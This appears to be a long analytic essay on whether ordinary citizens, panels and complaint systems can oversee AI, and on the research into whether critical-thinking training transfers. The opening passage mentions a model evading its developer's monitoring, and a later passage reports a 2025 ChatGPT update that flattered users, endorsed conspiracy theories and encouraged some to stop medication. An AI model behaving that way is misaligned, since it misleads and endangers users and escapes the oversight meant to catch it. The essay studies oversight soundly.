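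Overseeing AI also requires both, because alarms work for only some of its harms. When a council's housing system turns down the wrong families, some of them will notice and complain. The EU's right to complain to a national authority is one such alarm. But nobody can complain about a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and a model that evades its developer's monitoring has no victim to report it. For the risks that Anthropic and METR discuss, the public depends on patrols, such as the tests run by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, or on employees who speak out.

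Watchdogs may soon get better access. In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the same pledge within hours. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describe both pledges in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They object that evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company or government. The same objection applies to a sceptical public.

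### Turning complaints into evidence

A single complaint about an AI system usually proves little, since any system that serves millions of people will sometimes fail. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that people who think a particular system has harmed them send a report to an organisation. The organisation would analyse the reports together over time, and would decide in advance which patterns should lead to action.

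Dai and colleagues open with an update that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that the chatbot now flattered them, agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The company's own checks had missed the problem, so ordinary users did some real overseeing without any training. But the fault was easy to show in a funny screenshot, which spread quickly. Dai and colleagues contrast this case with accounts on Reddit of people who developed severe delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts led to articles in major publications, but OpenAI took no comparable action, perhaps partly because the problem was harder to fix.

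Medicine has the best-known working example. American patients and doctors can report suspected side effects of vaccines to a national database, and officials look for effects that people report unusually often for a particular vaccine. During the Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was limited to younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics who pooled the complaints found troubling patterns, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came out of the complaints as a whole.

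Pooling has a difficulty of its own, which is that some people complain more readily than others. Suppose disabled people make up 10 per cent of applicants to the council's housing system but send in 30 per cent of the reports. They may be treated worse, or they may just be readier to report. If analysts can assume that no group reports more than twice as readily as another, readiness alone could raise the disabled applicants' share to at most

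$$\frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 90} \approx 18 \text{ per cent,}$$

so a share of 30 per cent suggests worse treatment. The conclusion is only as good as the assumption, and somebody has to find out how people actually report.

It also matters who collects the reports. A developer can fix its own system quickly but can also ignore them. An outside group cannot change the system and has to rely on publicity or the courts. Drivers for ride-hailing apps pooled their pay records through the FairFare project, and the results helped them to organise and led to legislation. When the Mozilla Foundation used volunteers' reports to criticise YouTube's recommendations, YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

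All this assumes that people know when an AI system has affected them. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that they often do not, and that gaps between regulators leave some victims without redress. Governments could do more about this than critical thinking courses could, for example by requiring companies to tell people when AI has helped decide their case.

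### Briefing ordinary people on AI

People who have suffered harm can describe what went wrong, but they cannot say how much risk or inconvenience society as a whole should accept. Citizens' panels are meant to answer that sort of question. They also ease the motivation problem Downs described, because one panellist among 60 has a real influence on the result.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union held a citizens' panel on AI over three weekends from February to April 2024. According to its report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations to randomly chosen addresses, and 1,170 people (7.2 per cent) signed up. The organisers drew 60 of them by lot, aiming to match the population on region, language and sex while deliberately including extra young people. Each participant received 320 euros, and the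 organisers arranged childcare. Only three people dropped out.

The briefing began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence. Experts then answered the citizens' questions and commented on their drafts, and the citizens chose which themes to discuss. The organisers left out how the technology works because they considered such a panel's expertise "social and human, not technological". People who think good judgement depends on knowing the subject would call that a serious omission.

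Participants filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end, rating their agreement from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to the employment sector | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
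| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Nobody measured what the citizens had learned. The "AI test" chapter in the organisers' report covers a trial of software for transcribing and summarising the discussions. Participants wrote that those new to AI had learned a lot, though one or two said the panel did not know enough about AI's economic effects to comment on them.

The organisers wanted a general vision of AI's future, not detailed recommendations, which they feared would soon be out of date. The panel approved nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that humans should make the final decision in medicine. The citizens presented these in May 2024 to representatives of the Belgian government, the European institutions, business and civil society. By then negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act. The citizens complained that the Belgian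 media had shown little interest, and the organisers confirm that very few journalists came.

A citizens' assembly of 40 people met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 to discuss AI. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to take part. They used a weighted lottery to bring the final group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political leaning. The briefing included a talk on how AI works by Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, which is part of the technical university EPFL in Lausanne. The participants also heard from two members of parliament and an expert from a Swiss technology association.

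The 40 participants called for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit it, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs. In an exit questionnaire, they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. The organisers present the proposals as a basis for further discussion, and no public body had committed to adopting them.

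Two larger events used deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford University. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises how it works. Organisers first ask a random sample of people for their opinions. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and give their opinions again. Studies of these polls have often found that average opinions shift and that participants know more afterwards. On complex policy questions, political opponents sometimes move closer together.

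In October 2025 Fishkin's group polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions on jobs, health care and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares the results with those of control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans who did not deliberate. The Colorado sample is too small for fine distinctions. If half the sample favours a proposal, chance alone can shift that figure by about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 points for the national sample.

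A month later the same group ran a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. Its 503 participants were in samples meant to represent the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, and some answered participants' questions. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks and cautious about medical and financial ones, but they became more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation important for understanding what people expect, but it does not commit the company to any change in its products.

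### Who comes, and who briefs them

Lotteries do not make panels representative if hardly anyone accepts the invitation. In Switzerland, only 2.5 per cent of the people invited volunteered. Of those who answered the survey, 11.2 per cent placed themselves on the political right, compared with 6.8 per cent of the volunteers. The weighted lottery raised that share to 8.1 per cent. Weighting can correct for education or age, but organisers rarely know what the people who did not respond think about AI. In Belgium, the panellists rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 before the first session, so they were probably more interested in it than most of the public.

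Keen volunteers are an advantage if the aim is to have a few capable people look closely at a question. Their keenness becomes a problem only when organisers or politicians present the volunteers' conclusions as the considered view of the whole public.

Organisers also influence the outcome by choosing the questions and the speakers. The forum on AI agents asked how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will offer agents, and neither covers whether the companies have tested them properly. In Switzerland, a professor from the host institution gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day, and the assembly later proposed long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL first among its examples. The participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who get much of their briefing from one institution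 will find it hard to notice what it leaves out. The briefing may not have caused the proposal, though, because in the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10 per cent trusted technology companies.

Company sponsorship makes this worse, because the sponsor profits if people come to like the product. Meta has worked with the Stanford group on several such events. One, in June 2026, dealt with AI glasses and similar devices, which Meta sells, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that an earlier Meta forum on chatbots, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, left them with more positive views of AI. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy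 and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a later forum, after which more participants had used AI than before. In Turkey the share rose from nearly 70 per cent to 84 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the briefings were slanted, since anyone who spends a weekend discussing chatbots may well try one. But these events are closer to market research than to oversight, because they help companies learn what people will accept, and the participants are not there to inspect the companies.

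Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. In their view, companies and countries might all prefer to slow AI development down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. They argue that this trust requires independent checks and a witness every side believes, and that the assembly could be that witness. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI also aims to build citizens' deliberation into international talks. But someone would have to pay for a global assembly and choose its experts, and people in Beijing and Washington would have to agree that those choices were fair.

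### Whether rising trust shows learning

Participants' trust in AI or support for it rose in Belgium, in Switzerland and in Meta's 2024 forum. The Belgian organisers see this as confirmation that panels transform participants. Participants may have learned that AI is more useful, or less dangerous, than they had thought. They may also have warmed to it because they spent three weekends with friendly enthusiasts, or because they first saw 15 demonstrations of what it can do. The Belgian panel had no control group or knowledge test, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

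Better evidence comes from Norway, where Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberative poll, with a control group, on using AI in public services to decide where to settle refugees, help unemployed people into work, and grant parole. According to the abstract on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, people who had learned more about these uses became more supportive of them. Outside events are unlikely to explain this, because the control group lived through the same ones. But because the control group received no briefing, the study can't show whether a different briefing would have made people less supportive. To test that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups briefings by different experts and compare the results.

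Trust in AI in general is also the wrong thing to measure. A panel that had learned something would trust some systems and companies more and others less. The Belgian panel seems to have done some of this. Its average trust in AI rose, but it warned that monopolies held by a few companies could endanger democracy and asked for human control over weapons. Oddly, the panel listed rising unemployment, lost pay and threats to many professions among the risks of AI, yet at the end its members rated the threat to employment at only 1.5 out of 5. They may have thought good policy would prevent these harms, or they may not have connected their rating to the risks they had listed.

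The four panels show that, after a few days of preparation, ordinary people can sensibly discuss what they want from AI. None of the panels examined a developer's evidence about the safety of its own models, and nobody has yet tested whether a panel could question Anthropic and METR and reach a sound view of their disagreement.

### What decision-makers do with the results

Even a well-run panel cannot oversee AI if those in power can ignore it. In May 2026, seven months after the Stanford poll, Colorado's legislature passed a bill that repeals significant portions of the law the participants had discussed and delays the rest, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group. Under the original law, companies and public bodies would have had to disclose how their AI systems help to make decisions on hiring, loans, housing and similar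 matters. Under the new bill, they would only have to tell people that they are using an AI system, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The change also weakens the alarms, since a rejected tenant who knows only that AI played a part has little information for judging whether it made a mistake.

California's government invited the public more widely, though it promised little more. In May 2026 it opened an online consultation on AI to every resident. Participants wanted above all to hold AI companies responsible for harm, and one asked the state to make the companies "open up their black box". The results will help to guide policy, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), but this wording leaves the government free to choose which results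 to act on.

Panels have had more effect where politicians committed in advance to a next step. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider, among other things, the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and required a parliamentary committee to examine its recommendations. The assembly recommended change, the committee largely agreed, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. Abortion is a moral question on which most people already had a view, so the case is weak evidence about technical subjects, but it shows that a government can give a panel influence without giving it the final decision.

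### People who were not in the room

Panels leave almost everyone out. If a new panel of 60 people met every month, only about one in 1,250 of Britain's roughly 54 million adults would serve on one in sixty years of adult life. The others would have to live under the resulting rules without having chosen the panellists or being able to vote them out.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), arguing that giving panels power asks other citizens to defer blindly to people who may think quite differently from them. More effective briefing makes this problem worse. If the Belgian panellists moved from distrust of AI to trust while the rest of the country did not, their final opinions no longer reflected those of the public they came from.

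Defenders can reply that citizens already defer to judges, regulators and scientists they did not choose, and that an advisory panel adds a voice from outside those circles. This is a good reply as long as elected politicians make the decisions and have to explain publicly why they accept or reject the advice. Lafont sees a place for panels that contribute to public debate rather than settle matters for everyone. Dai and colleagues suggest another safeguard. They argue that the consent of the governed has to continue after a system is in use, so people who were not consulted beforehand should still be able to report problems and see them acted on.

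In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes this as a massive undertaking that would probably need legislation, and suggests that automated moderators could make mass deliberation online more realistic. Such a system would cost far less than hiring halls and human moderators, but citizens would then be discussing AI under the guidance of an AI system that would itself need checking.

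Until something like that exists, people outside a panel can benefit from its work only if they hear about it and have reason to believe it was fair. They do not have to repeat the work, but they do have to distinguish an independent panel from one that a company or ministry has set up to serve its own interests. In Belgium, few people outside the panel can have known it existed.

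## Does training carry over to problems it did not cover?

While a panel's organisers can brief its members on the question they have to decide, schools can't prepare pupils in the same way, because nobody knows what AI companies will be claiming when today's pupils are forty. Teachers have to work with adverts, medicines or historical documents and hope that the lessons carry over. All four views rely on lessons carrying over to some degree, the general-skill view most of all. Even a citizen who only watches for trouble has to see that a lesson about car makers applies to the AI company in the news. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how often such transfer happens.

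### Shared elements

In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published experiments on whether practice at one task improves another. In one, people estimated the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after every guess, until they were good at it. They then estimated the areas of other shapes, and all but one improved less on these than on shapes like those they had practised. Even neighbouring sizes seemed to require separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42, and most people's errors jumped like this too often to be explained by chance.

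Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only to the extent that the two share elements. Thorndike later tested the old belief that Latin trains the mind. According to Willingham in American Educator, Thorndike compared high school pupils' test scores in autumn and spring and found that taking Latin had not improved them.

The theory does not specify what counts as an element. The exception in the rectangle experiment suggests that an idea can be one. The person who did not do worse on the new shapes had apparently noticed a tendency to guess too low and made a habit of correcting for it, which works for triangles as well as rectangles. A rule such as "ask who paid for the test" might likewise be an element shared by a lesson about medicines and a company's claim about AI.

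### Knowing the answer and not using it

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor treating a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would not affect the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, only 4 of 50 students thought of it.

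Other students first memorised three short stories, supposedly for a test of recall. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass. He sends small groups down many roads at once. The experimenters then gave the students the doctor's puzzle. They told 12 students that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 solved it. They gave the other 15 no hint, and only three solved it, two of them partially. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories.

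These figures give a rough idea of where transfer fails. To reuse a solution, a person has to notice that it fits and then apply it:

$$P(\text{use}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{apply after noticing})$$

If the hint made everyone notice, the chance of applying the solution was 11/12, or 0.92. Without the hint, 20 per cent of students used it, so the chance of noticing was about $0.20 / 0.92 \approx 0.22$. In a further experiment, where students memorised only the fortress story, 43 per cent solved the puzzle before the hint and 76 per cent in all, which puts the chance of noticing at about 0.57. The groups were small, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.57 may be due to chance. But it is what one would expect if people notice less when they have more memories to search. That would be a problem for middle-aged voters, who have a great many memories.

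The finding has held up. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) looked back over studies of this type and observed that people reuse solutions unprompted much less often when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

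Students taking a critical thinking test already know that they need to think critically. The average effect of 0.30 that the Abrami team found is therefore some evidence of whether trained students can apply what they learned, but very little of whether they would notice the need for it.

### From a worksheet to a risk report

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that the debate about far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". One experimenter would change the subject matter, another the delay before the test, and both would call the result far transfer. The paper proposes nine dimensions along which a lesson and its later use can differ. Three concern what people learn and how researchers measure it, and six concern the context. The table applies them to the step that democratic oversight requires.

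| Dimension | An exercise in class | Judging a company's claim that its AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Skill learned | Following a set procedure | Using a loose principle, such as asking what a test could have missed |
| Change in performance | More right answers | Raising the question at all |
| Demands on memory | The worksheet names the principle | The person has to recall it unaided |
| Subject | Advertisements or medicines | AI models and their safeguards |
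| Place | A classroom | A sofa, with a phone |
| Time | The same week | Ten or thirty years later |
| Purpose | A mark | Deciding how to vote, or whether to worry |
| Company | A teacher and classmates | Nobody, or friends who have taken sides |
| Form | Printed questions | A headline, a video clip or a 186-page report |

The gap between critical thinking training and overseeing AI is large on every row of the table. The students who read the fortress story faced a smaller gap. They got the puzzle minutes later, in the same experiment and the same printed form, and little had changed except the subject and the purpose of the task. Most of them still missed the connection.

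Barnett and Ceci also concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. A course might carry over well to new subjects but poorly across years, and an average would not show that difference.

### Chess, music and memory exercises

Some educators have tried to get far transfer by strengthening a mental capacity through exercise, on the theory that this helps with every task that draws on it. The usual target is working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Chess and music lessons are supposed to strengthen general abilities in the same way.

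*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments with children and young adolescents. Chess lessons improved thinking skills and school results by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, music lessons by 0.16 and working memory training by 0.12. But the gains were smaller in better-designed experiments. In weaker ones, the control group did nothing special, so the trained children may have done better simply because they were excited by something new or expected to improve. When the control group also had a new activity, the effect of music fell from 0.25 to 0.03 and that of memory training from 0.18 to 0.05. The only chess study with such a control group found an effect of 0.10. Memory training did reliably improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 even when the control group had a new activity.

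Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet attribute this to clever people being more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Similarly, people with a philosophy degree may reason well because good reasoners are more likely to study philosophy, rather than because the degree taught them to.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of existing meta-analyses. They added video games and "exergames", which combine mental training with physical activity, and covered adults and older people as well as children. After they allowed for placebo effects and publication bias, the overall far-transfer effect was zero, and the differences between programmes and between age groups were no larger than chance would produce. They call the failure of trained skills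 to generalise "an invariant of human cognition".

The zero variation between programmes partly answers Barnett and Ceci. The programmes all seem to have failed, whereas a mix of helpful and harmful ones could also have averaged zero. In a later article, *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala conclude that researchers should turn to near transfer or to other ways of improving cognition.

Sala and colleagues' point about sample sizes also applies to research on critical thinking. The median study had about 20 people in each group. A study that small has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is around 0.9. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.30, the Abrami team's figure, would take about 175 people in each group. Critical thinking studies also often compare a new course with ordinary lessons, so novelty may account for part of their gains.

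### Capacities and rules

Nobody in these experiments learned what a comparison group is for or why small samples mislead, so the results cannot show whether people who learn such principles in critical thinking lessons would apply them to other problems. Sala and Gobet therefore go beyond their data when they recommend that schools teach the material of particular subjects "rather than general principles".

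Richard Nisbett, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and several colleagues had built a research programme on this distinction in the 1980s. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes the history. Nineteenth-century educators thought exercise strengthened memory, reasoning and will as it strengthens muscles. William James and then Thorndike discredited that idea, and psychologists went on to assume that teaching abstract rules was useless too. Lehman and colleagues thought there was little evidence for this second conclusion.

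Some rules are hard to teach. In a common experiment, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, but few people get it. Yet people do well when the rule is that receipts for more than $20 need a signature, and they check the large receipts and the unsigned ones. In one study, a whole course in logic did not improve performance on the card puzzle, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did. Lehman and colleagues concluded that teaching works best with rules that people already partly use in daily life.

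That is encouraging for oversight, since much of it is checking whether obligations are met. Suppose a law allows a company to release an AI model only after an outside evaluator has tested it. An inspector should check whether the released models were tested and whether any untested models were released. Judging the quality of the tests is a different sort of problem, for which statistical rules are the most useful.

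### Teaching a rule about samples

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that the larger a random sample is, the more closely it is likely to match the population it came from. Some of the 347 participants, adults and high school students from New Jersey suburbs, read four pages about the law and watched an experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn. Some read three worked examples about everyday matters. Others did both, which took about 25 minutes. All of them then commented in writing on 15 stories to which the law applied. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays out more.

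Untrained people used statistical ideas in 42 per cent of their answers. This rose to 56 per cent with the gumball lesson, 54 per cent with the examples and 64 per cent with both. Among the answers that used statistical ideas, the share that used them correctly rose from 54 to 71 per cent. The lesson did not make people much more likely to complain about samples that were large enough. On three of the seven problems that tested this, trained people made the mistake about 16 per cent of the time and untrained people about 10 per cent. On the other four, the training made little difference.

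Next, Fong and colleagues randomly assigned 166 students to four groups. One group got no training. Each of the others got the gumball lesson and examples from a single field: chance devices such as lotteries, measurable matters such as sport, or personal judgements such as choosing a college. The trained students improved about equally in all three fields, though under Thorndike's theory they should have improved most in the one they had studied.

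Based on this research, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* says that sessions of less than an hour can teach people to reason about everyday events. But the participants took the test immediately, and the trained groups' booklet said that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues argue that this hint did not cause the improvement, because people who got only a one-sentence definition of the law scored 44 per cent, hardly better than people who got nothing. However, Gick and Holyoak's results suggest that a hint helps much more when people have already learned something relevant, so it could still have helped the trained groups. These two experiments are evidence against Thorndike because they show that people can apply a rule across subjects when told it is relevant, but they do not show that people notice its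 relevance by themselves.

In a further experiment, Fong and colleagues removed the hint. They telephoned 193 men picked at random from a statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week of term and half in the last. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport, and nobody voiced any suspicion. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that winning the award takes an unusually good year, which a player is unlikely to repeat. The share of students who gave an answer of this sort rose from 16 per cent at the start of term to 37 per cent at the end. On a question about batting averages, it rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

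By Barnett and Ceci's criteria, the call tested transfer over a greater distance than most experiments do, because its subject, place, purpose and form all differed from those of the course. But little time had passed, since the course was just ending. The study also did not compare these students with others who were not taking statistics, so some of the gain may have come from spending a term at university.

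The course made no difference to students' answers on the other two questions. One was about tie-breaks in squash. The other asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance, which comes closest to what a citizen does with a company's safety research. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for either failure. They add that brief training may help only with problems that some untrained people already answer statistically. The hardest questions about AI may not be among them.

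### Years of practice, and a game

Lehman and colleagues tested the effects of longer training. They gave problems about everyday events to first- and third-year graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at Michigan, then retested the first-years two years later. Psychology and medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about samples and about causes that are easy to confuse. Psychology, medicine and law improved their reasoning about rules like the one on the cards. Chemistry did not improve any of these kinds of reasoning.

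If age or practice at taking tests explained the gains, the chemists should have improved too. Lehman and colleagues attribute the difference to what each field teaches. Doctors and psychologists constantly deal with uncertain causes and learn to ask for comparison groups, lawyers deal with permissions and obligations, and chemists can mostly rely on causes that always produce the same effect. The study is good evidence that people can learn general rules within one subject and use them outside it. But the training took two years, full time, and graduate schools had selected the students for ability.

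Researchers on decision-making have also tried shorter training. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that one session with a training video or computer game made people less prone to several common biases, and that some of the benefit remained two to three months later. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether such training works when nobody mentions it. Graduate students on professional courses played the game either before or after working on a business case that was modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and did not look like a test of bias. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the worse option, which looked right only to someone seeking evidence for a conclusion already in mind.

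The students had to decide whether to launch despite worrying test data, which is quite like the decisions AI companies face, and they got no hint to use their training. That makes the experiment one of the optimists' best pieces of evidence. But the timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who played the game first, and the research team included one of the game's original testers. The students also had the evidence in front of them and a reason to study it, so the result is better evidence about executives and panellists than about voters.

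### What a recent review adds

*Easier Said Than Taught* (Yang, 2026), published in an education journal at the University of Connecticut, reviews 31 works on critical thinking at university. Yang concludes that near transfer is reliable if teachers explicitly build critical thinking into their subject, but that far transfer is hard to achieve. This is a narrative review, so Yang chose and interpreted the studies without pooling their results. The evidence on far transfer is thin. Only two of the 11 studies Yang describes in detail tested it, and one of those is by Fong and colleagues from 1986.

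The other comes from an eight-week course on electricity and magnetism at an Ethiopian university. Students whose lessons included critical thinking did better than a control group on critical thinking problems in physics, but the groups did not differ on everyday problems. The researchers thought it was feasible to teach skills that carry over within the sciences, but not skills that carry over from the sciences to everyday life.

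Yang also describes studies by van Peppen and colleagues that complicate Gick and Holyoak's account. Many students recognised that a principle was relevant and could recall it, but failed to apply it correctly. People who recall a principle may be much less likely to apply it successfully in statistics than with the fortress story. If so, a hint would solve only part of the problem.

### What helps, and where citizens could get it

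Comparing examples seems to help people notice when a solution they have seen fits a new problem. In 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that students who read one story rarely reused its solution unprompted, even when the experimenter stated the principle behind it. Students who read two stories with the same solution did so reliably. However, when other researchers used the two-story procedure in 1986 and put six minutes and a change of setting between the stories and the puzzle, students again failed to reuse the solution. Willingham reports a more hopeful result in American Educator. Business students compared two solved negotiations, one about international shipping and one about a spring break trip. Two weeks later, they were more likely to use the solution on a new problem than students who had read both negotiations without comparing them.

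Teaching a rule together with examples of it also helps, as the New Jersey results suggest, and so does long practice. Willingham says that with enough practice, people see at once that a problem about cars or savings is about sample size. In another study that Yang describes, physics students spent a course comparing their measurements with a theoretical model and improving their methods. They were four times as likely as other students to identify or explain a limitation of the model. Although this is near transfer, the difference was still there in a laboratory course the following year.

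Public life supplies plenty of varied examples of misleading claims, and any newspaper reader over fifty has come across some about cigarettes, cars, banks and medicines. Hardly anyone compares them to see what they have in common, which schools could do cheaply. Good practice is harder to provide because it works best when people find out whether they were right. Someone who wrongly trusts a company's claim about a rare danger will probably never learn of the mistake, because the danger usually doesn't occur.

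Prompts may be the easiest thing to add, because someone else can supply them when they are needed. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, a single sentence raised the success rate from 20 to 92 per cent, though it pointed to a few stories that the students had just memorised. Journalists could end every story about an AI safety test by saying who ran it, how many cases they tried and what the test could not have detected, and a regulator could require companies to put the same facts at the top of their reports. Nobody seems to have tested such prompts on claims about AI. In Fong and colleagues' research, a reminder did nothing for people who hadn't learned the principle, so a general plea to think critically would probably achieve little. Companies that write their own prompts will also choose questions they can answer well.

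Panels already provide most of these conditions. Members know their job is to question what they hear, and a moderator can remind them of a principle when an expert's claim calls for it. An evaluator's staff also get the long practice, while a voter reading a headline usually gets neither the reminders nor the practice.

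## Do trained people use their skills on political questions?

Prompts and practice do little for people who don't want to question a claim about AI. Some won't examine it at all, and others will examine it only if they dislike it. Someone who distrusts AI companies may check Anthropic's assurances closely but accept METR's criticisms without checking them, while an admirer of the companies may do the opposite. Teaching people to reason better may not change either habit.

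### What an informed vote is worth

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) Anthony Downs compared what political information costs a voter with what the voter can expect to gain from it. Studying the parties' AI policies pays only if

$$p \cdot q \cdot B > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that one vote decides the election, $q$ is the chance that studying leads the voter to a better choice, $B$ is how much better off the voter would be under the better party, and $C$ is the cost of the study, mostly in time.

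Suppose $p$ is one in ten million, $q$ is one in ten and $B$ is £1,000. The expected gain is then a thousandth of a penny, which is worth less than the time it takes to glance at a manifesto. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. Downs expected such voters to pick up whatever information reached them without effort and to leave much of the analysis to others.

The expected gain is larger for voters who care about everyone else. If the better party would be worth £100 to each of Britain's 54 million adults, it rises to £54. That might justify an evening's reading, but hardly the day or more that Anthropic's 186 pages would take. AI is also only one of many issues at an election, so $q$ is probably well below one in ten. Training can reduce $C$, because a practised reader gets through a report faster, but it does not change $p$.

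Many people follow politics closely for reasons Downs's argument does not cover. They enjoy it, feel a duty to follow it, or support a party the way others support a football team. These people are the most likely to use their skills on a political question, and many of them have already taken a side.

### Schooling and political knowledge

If education made people more interested in politics, it could overcome some of this indifference. Educated people do know more about politics. In 1996 Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that education predicted Americans' political knowledge better than anything else they measured, even after allowing for 19 other characteristics. But people who stay in education may differ in intelligence, personality and family background from those who leave, and might have known more anyway.

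*The Effect of Education on Political Knowledge* (Weinschenk and Dawes, 2019) reviews attempts to separate these explanations. Benjamin Highton used a survey that followed the same Americans from the end of school into their fifties. In their twenties, thirties and fifties, college graduates knew more about politics than the others, but they had already known more at 18, before starting college. But a Danish study by Rasmussen found that education still predicted political knowledge after controlling for intelligence and personality.

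Weinschenk and Dawes studied identical twins, who share their genes and their childhood home. In an ordinary analysis, education had a clear positive effect on political knowledge. When they compared each twin only with the other, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. The true effect may still not be zero, because identical twins tend to get similar amounts of schooling and the estimate depends on the pairs whose schooling differed. Errors in recording their schooling also pull the estimate towards zero.

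Related attitudes show a similar pattern. Kelly and Feng, of Oxford and Uppsala universities, conclude that education is a proxy for family background, not a cause of trust in politics. Educated people are also less likely to hold authoritarian views. A study of Norwegian twins traced most of that link to genes and childhood, though education still played a part, according to PsyPost's *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*.

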